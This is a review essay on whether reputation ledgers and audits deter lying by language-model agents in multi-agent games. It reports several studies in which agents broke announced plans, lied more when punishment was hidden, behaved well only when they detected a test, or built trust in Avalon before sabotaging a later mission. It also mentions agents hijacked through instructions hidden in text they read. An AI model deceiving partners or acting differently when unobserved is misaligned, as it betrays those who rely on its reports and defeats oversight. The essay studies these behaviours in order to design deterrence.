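In an experiment reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, heard the other announcements and then acted. Everyone then saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs, so any lie was visible to the whole group. Each agent gave the others trust scores from 1 to 5 and saw those scores again when it made its next plan.

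The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups of five copies of the same model.

| Game | Model | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (shared bill) | GPT-5.2 | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Diner's dilemma (shared bill) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6–28% |
| Public goods (shared pool) | Llama 4 Maverick | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| Public goods (shared pool) | GPT-5.2 | 97–100% | 1% by the ninth |
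| Weakest link (lowest effort counts) | Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 10% by the tenth |
| Tragedy of the commons (shared fishery) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 41% by the tenth |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one player must pay) | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 33–38% from the fifth |

Models responded differently to seeing every broken promise, and the same model could respond differently from one game to another. Shi and colleagues also had no comparison groups without access to the history, so the declines may reflect experience with the game rather than concern for reputation.

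In the diner's dilemma, a recorded lie can leave the liar no worse off even if everyone reads the record. Five diners split the bill, and each does better in a single round by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order. Each earns 2 if they all order the expensive meal and 3 if they all order the cheap one. A diner who no longer believes the liar's promise to order the cheap meal will order the expensive one, but if she would have done so anyway, her distrust doesn't hurt the liar.

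Some broken announcements did no harm. Llama agents broke 98 per cent of theirs in this game, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. They earned almost 3 each. A ledger of broken announcements would make them look as bad as the GPT agents, who promised the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.

Honesty can also improve without any gain in cooperation. When Claude and GPT agents played a dining game together, about 90 per cent of first-round announcements were false. By the fourth round, every agent truthfully announced that it would order the expensive meal. Trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4, but payoffs stayed at 2 because no agent had changed its order.

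In mixed groups, some agents failed to act on the record. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents promised to do the same, but they then ordered the expensive one. The earnings gap lasted for all ten rounds, although the Llama agent could see that the others had broken their promises.

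### Punishment that agents can see

In the market experiment, merchants had to work out why they were losing sales. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how much agents knew about punishment. Five copies of the same model played 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back 0.32 of each token it contributed. Agents could announce their plans and elected a manager who saw every contribution and could reduce an agent's earnings.

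In the visible condition, every agent was told whom the manager had punished and why. In the hidden condition, only the punished agent was told. In the anonymous condition, the punished agent was shown its loss but given no explanation. An agent counted as deceptive if its contribution differed from its stated plan by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25 per cent of the stated amount.

| Model | Deceptive messages, visible punishment | Deceptive messages, anonymous punishment |
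|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

When punishment was hidden, the deception rates for Claude and Grok were 0.6 and 2.6 per cent, between their rates in the other two conditions. Gemini was most deceptive when punishment was hidden, at 11.3 per cent, and DeepSeek never lied.

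Seyedin and colleagues conclude that visible punishment keeps most models honest, but the differences are small. Each figure comes from five runs with at most 500 public messages in total, so the increase for GPT-4o is at most 12 messages. They don't report how much the runs varied. The game also had no reputation system, and managers could punish agents for any reason, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of a ledger of lies.

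Punishment may affect contributions and honesty differently. Qwen agents contributed nothing when they had no manager and could not talk to one another. With both a manager and communication, they contributed in 56 to 76 per cent of cases but still broke 13 to 33 per cent of their promises. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager for the higher contributions, but communication without a manager also raised Qwen's rate to 62 per cent.

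### A record of neighbours' truthfulness

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a ledger, because agents could see one in only some runs. Twenty copies of gpt-5-mini built up industry and armies, used a shared natural resource and could attack their neighbours. Each turn, an agent could announce whom it would attack next turn, or that it would attack nobody. The ledger summarised how often each neighbour had done what it announced.

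Agents broke 44 per cent of their announcements, or 65 per cent when their instructions allowed lying. The record left these rates largely unchanged. It reduced attacks after a promise of peace, but such attacks followed only 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements. In most of the other broken announcements, an agent threatened an attack and then either did not carry it out or attacked a different neighbour.

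Empty threats may have continued because they had few consequences for the agent making them. A neighbour that knows an agent bluffs can ignore its next threat, but a neighbour attacked after a promise of peace has reason to arm itself or retaliate. Some of the recorded lies may also have been changes of plan, since agents received new information between the announcement and the attack.

Groups nevertheless did better with the record. They exhausted the shared resource in 13 per cent of runs without it and in none with it. Where agents had no permission to lie, the amount left at the end rose from 40 to 54 per cent of the original stock. The number of attacks hardly changed. A record can improve results for a group without making its members more truthful, perhaps because agents who read it use it to decide which announcements to believe.

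### Partner choice and cooperation

Reputation has more clearly affected whom agents choose to deal with. In the game *Avalon*, some players secretly belong to an evil side and can sabotage a mission if the others put them on the team. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes 188 games in which agents remembered earlier games, including who had played which role. Players with a high reputation were on teams 46 per cent more often than others.

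This measures inclusion and exclusion, and does not show that anyone lied less. The game also assigns the roles, and an evil player has to deceive the others to win. A lie in that role is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will behave on the good side. The agents seem to have understood this, since they described the same player as "straightforward" when good and "subtle" when evil.

Evil players with a higher reasoning-effort setting let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one in 75 per cent of games, compared with 36 per cent at the lower setting. The hostile sender in Sobel's model builds trust in the same way. A more capable agent may do more to protect its record and still use that record to prepare a larger lie.

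Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied cooperation in several settings, including a helping game among strangers. Each potential recipient, whether helped or not, posted a public message about their partner in one of five tones, some approving and others critical. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, such gossip can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of at least one third. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to help.

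Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models and found that gossip increased cooperation, and that agents identified and shut out newcomers who exploited others. They did not measure misreports, since refusing to help is not a lie and nobody audited the gossip. They did find that agents could often cope with false messages by comparing several reports with their own experience. The prompts could also explain how reputation sustains cooperation, so some agents may have been following the theory rather than responding to exclusion.

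Models designed to reason step by step cooperated when this benefited them and refused when it did not. Ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it left them worse off. Good behavior under a ledger is therefore weaker evidence of deterrence in a chat model than in a reasoning model.

### Whether agents have a reputation to lose

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation cannot work for current language-model agents. They compare giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, in whom distinct personalities share one name. They list eight requirements for reputation and argue that these agents fail to meet them.

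| What reputation requires | Why agents fall short, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A lasting identity | Operators can change the model, instructions, tools or memory under the same name |
| Consistent conduct | Behaviour changes with the instructions and can drift during a conversation |
| Repeated dealings | The next encounter may be with a different configuration |
| Memory | Weights stay fixed during use, and operators can edit or delete stored memories |
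| Observable conduct | An agent may behave well only when it detects a test |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A loss of reputation causes no lasting change in the agent |
| Costly new identities | A fresh copy costs almost nothing |
| Learning from others' punishment | Each agent sees only its own context |

Identity is a serious problem for any ledger that lists agents by name, because an operator can replace the model behind the name. Readers may then avoid an honest new model because its predecessor lied, or trust a dishonest one because its predecessor made a hundred accurate reports. An outsider can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads, and readers would learn little from the resulting entry about how the agent normally behaves.

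Hu and colleagues suggest linking each identity to one configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. But an operator could then clear an agent's record by changing one word of its instructions. To prevent this, either the evaluation would have to be good enough to detect a liar, or every new configuration would have to earn trust from the beginning, like the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

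Whether an agent counts as consistent depends partly on what readers of its record want to predict. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement it made in Shi and colleagues' weakest-link game but broke 62 per cent of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, so its record in one game would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the other. GPT-5.2, however, behaved much the same way in every round of the diner's dilemma, so a record of those rounds would have been useful to anyone about to play that game with it.

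Hu and colleagues set too high a standard for sensitivity to sanctions. They mention that exclusion activates brain regions involved in physical pain, and argue that an agent has to experience reputational damage as a loss. The deterrence condition requires only that the agent reports differently when a lie would have worse consequences for it, much as a thermostat responds to temperature without feeling discomfort. The agent also doesn't need to have been punished before or to remember earlier sessions, because a platform can put the rule and the agent's record in the context each time.

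The evidence on whether agents respond to such information is mixed. The merchants in version C kept fabricating despite the penalty, which supports Hu and colleagues, and merchants that received a note but had no memory soon relapsed. But an agent with fixed weights can still adjust to what it has just seen. After a single round of the diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 went from breaking all its announcements to breaking 6 per cent of them.

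Hu and colleagues also overstate the effect of free new names when they write that cooperation collapses. In Friedman and Resnick's model, much of it survives if newcomers have to earn trust. Hu and colleagues also cite a result showing that fake identities can manipulate any useful reputation system that treats all participants alike. A ledger in which only a trusted auditor can make entries does not treat everyone alike, so fake reviewers cannot fill it with false entries.

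They accept that reputation can work in more controlled settings, and they attribute the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents, to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of manipulation. A company that runs a fixed set of agents on its own platform could provide the same conditions. Their argument is therefore stronger for an open market, where agents can change and disappear without notice, than for language models in general.

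Instead of reputation, Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring agents continuously and restricting them when they deviate from declared rules. This could stop an unauthorized payment, but it is less helpful when an agent reports information that only it has. Monitoring cannot detect a lie about that information until somebody learns the truth, and by then the only options are an audit and a consequence.

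### Keeping the record in the operator's name

Even if an agent cannot bear a sanction, its operator usually can. An operator has money and customers to lose, remembers earlier entries, and can change the agent's instructions, pay for retraining or choose another model. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, no operator investigated why sales were falling. An operator who did could add a note like the one in version D. Real merchants might then become more honest under the penalty even if the models could not work out the cause themselves. But an operator who found that fabrication was still profitable could instruct the agent to continue.

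A shared record can also make lying more likely to have a consequence. Suppose an operator runs 50 agents with the same instructions. As in the running example, a lie gains 10, an audit exposes one lie in five, and a permanent entry on an agent's own record must reduce its payoff by about 5.6 per episode to deter lying. If one entry marks all 50 agents and their instructions make them all lie, an audit will almost certainly expose at least one lie in the first episode. A loss of about 1.1 per agent per episode is then enough to deter lying.

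But mistaken audits become a bigger problem. If each of an operator's 50 honest agents has a 5 per cent chance of a false entry per episode, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them will get one. Readers should therefore compare how often operators' agents receive entries, instead of avoiding an operator after its first entry. In this example, 50 liars would collect about 10 entries per episode, compared with between 2 and 3 for 50 honest agents.

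Hu and colleagues agree that many agents today have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They expect this to become less common as agents delegate work to other agents. A person at the end of a long chain may take the blame for conduct they could neither understand nor control, and some agents may eventually have no owner and pay for their own operation. They discuss a proposal by Arbel and colleagues for "algorithmic corporations", companies that people own but AI systems run. Such a company could hold property and go to court in its own name, so it would have something to lose.

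Hu and colleagues also accept that large deposits could make it too expensive to keep creating new identities, but they consider this economic regulation rather than reputation. The distinction matters little for deterring lies. If a lie gains 10 and audits expose one lie in five, having to forfeit a deposit of more than 50 when caught is enough to deter an agent from lying, provided that whoever controls its conduct also bears the loss. Readers could require a deposit before relying on an agent, even if they did not know who owned the agent or whether it was still running the same model.
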